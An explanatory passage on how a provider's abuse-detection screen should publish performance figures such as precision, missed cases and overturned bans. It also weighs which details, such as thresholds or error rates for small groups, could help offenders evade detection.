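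Laboratory medicine has a similar problem with rare events, such as a blood sample labeled with the wrong patient's name. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, recommends reporting precision, false alerts, missed cases, alerts per specimen tested and the resulting workload for staff. Reporting missed cases matters because a provider could raise its precision by acting only on the most obvious offenders.

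Publishing the features the screen uses, its exact thresholds and the links it follows could help offenders avoid detection. Precision and reversals for each action are much less useful to them, since they don't show how to avoid a flag. Error rates for small groups are riskier to publish. If the provider revealed that it almost never flags verified university accounts, offenders would try to buy or steal them.

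The provider could publish yearly figures for broad groups and give the finer detail to an outside auditor. It could also publish recall as a wide range, because offenders who saw an exact low figure would know that they probably wouldn't be caught. This risk justifies some secrecy, but not withholding how many bans the provider overturned or how many of the bans it audited were wrong.
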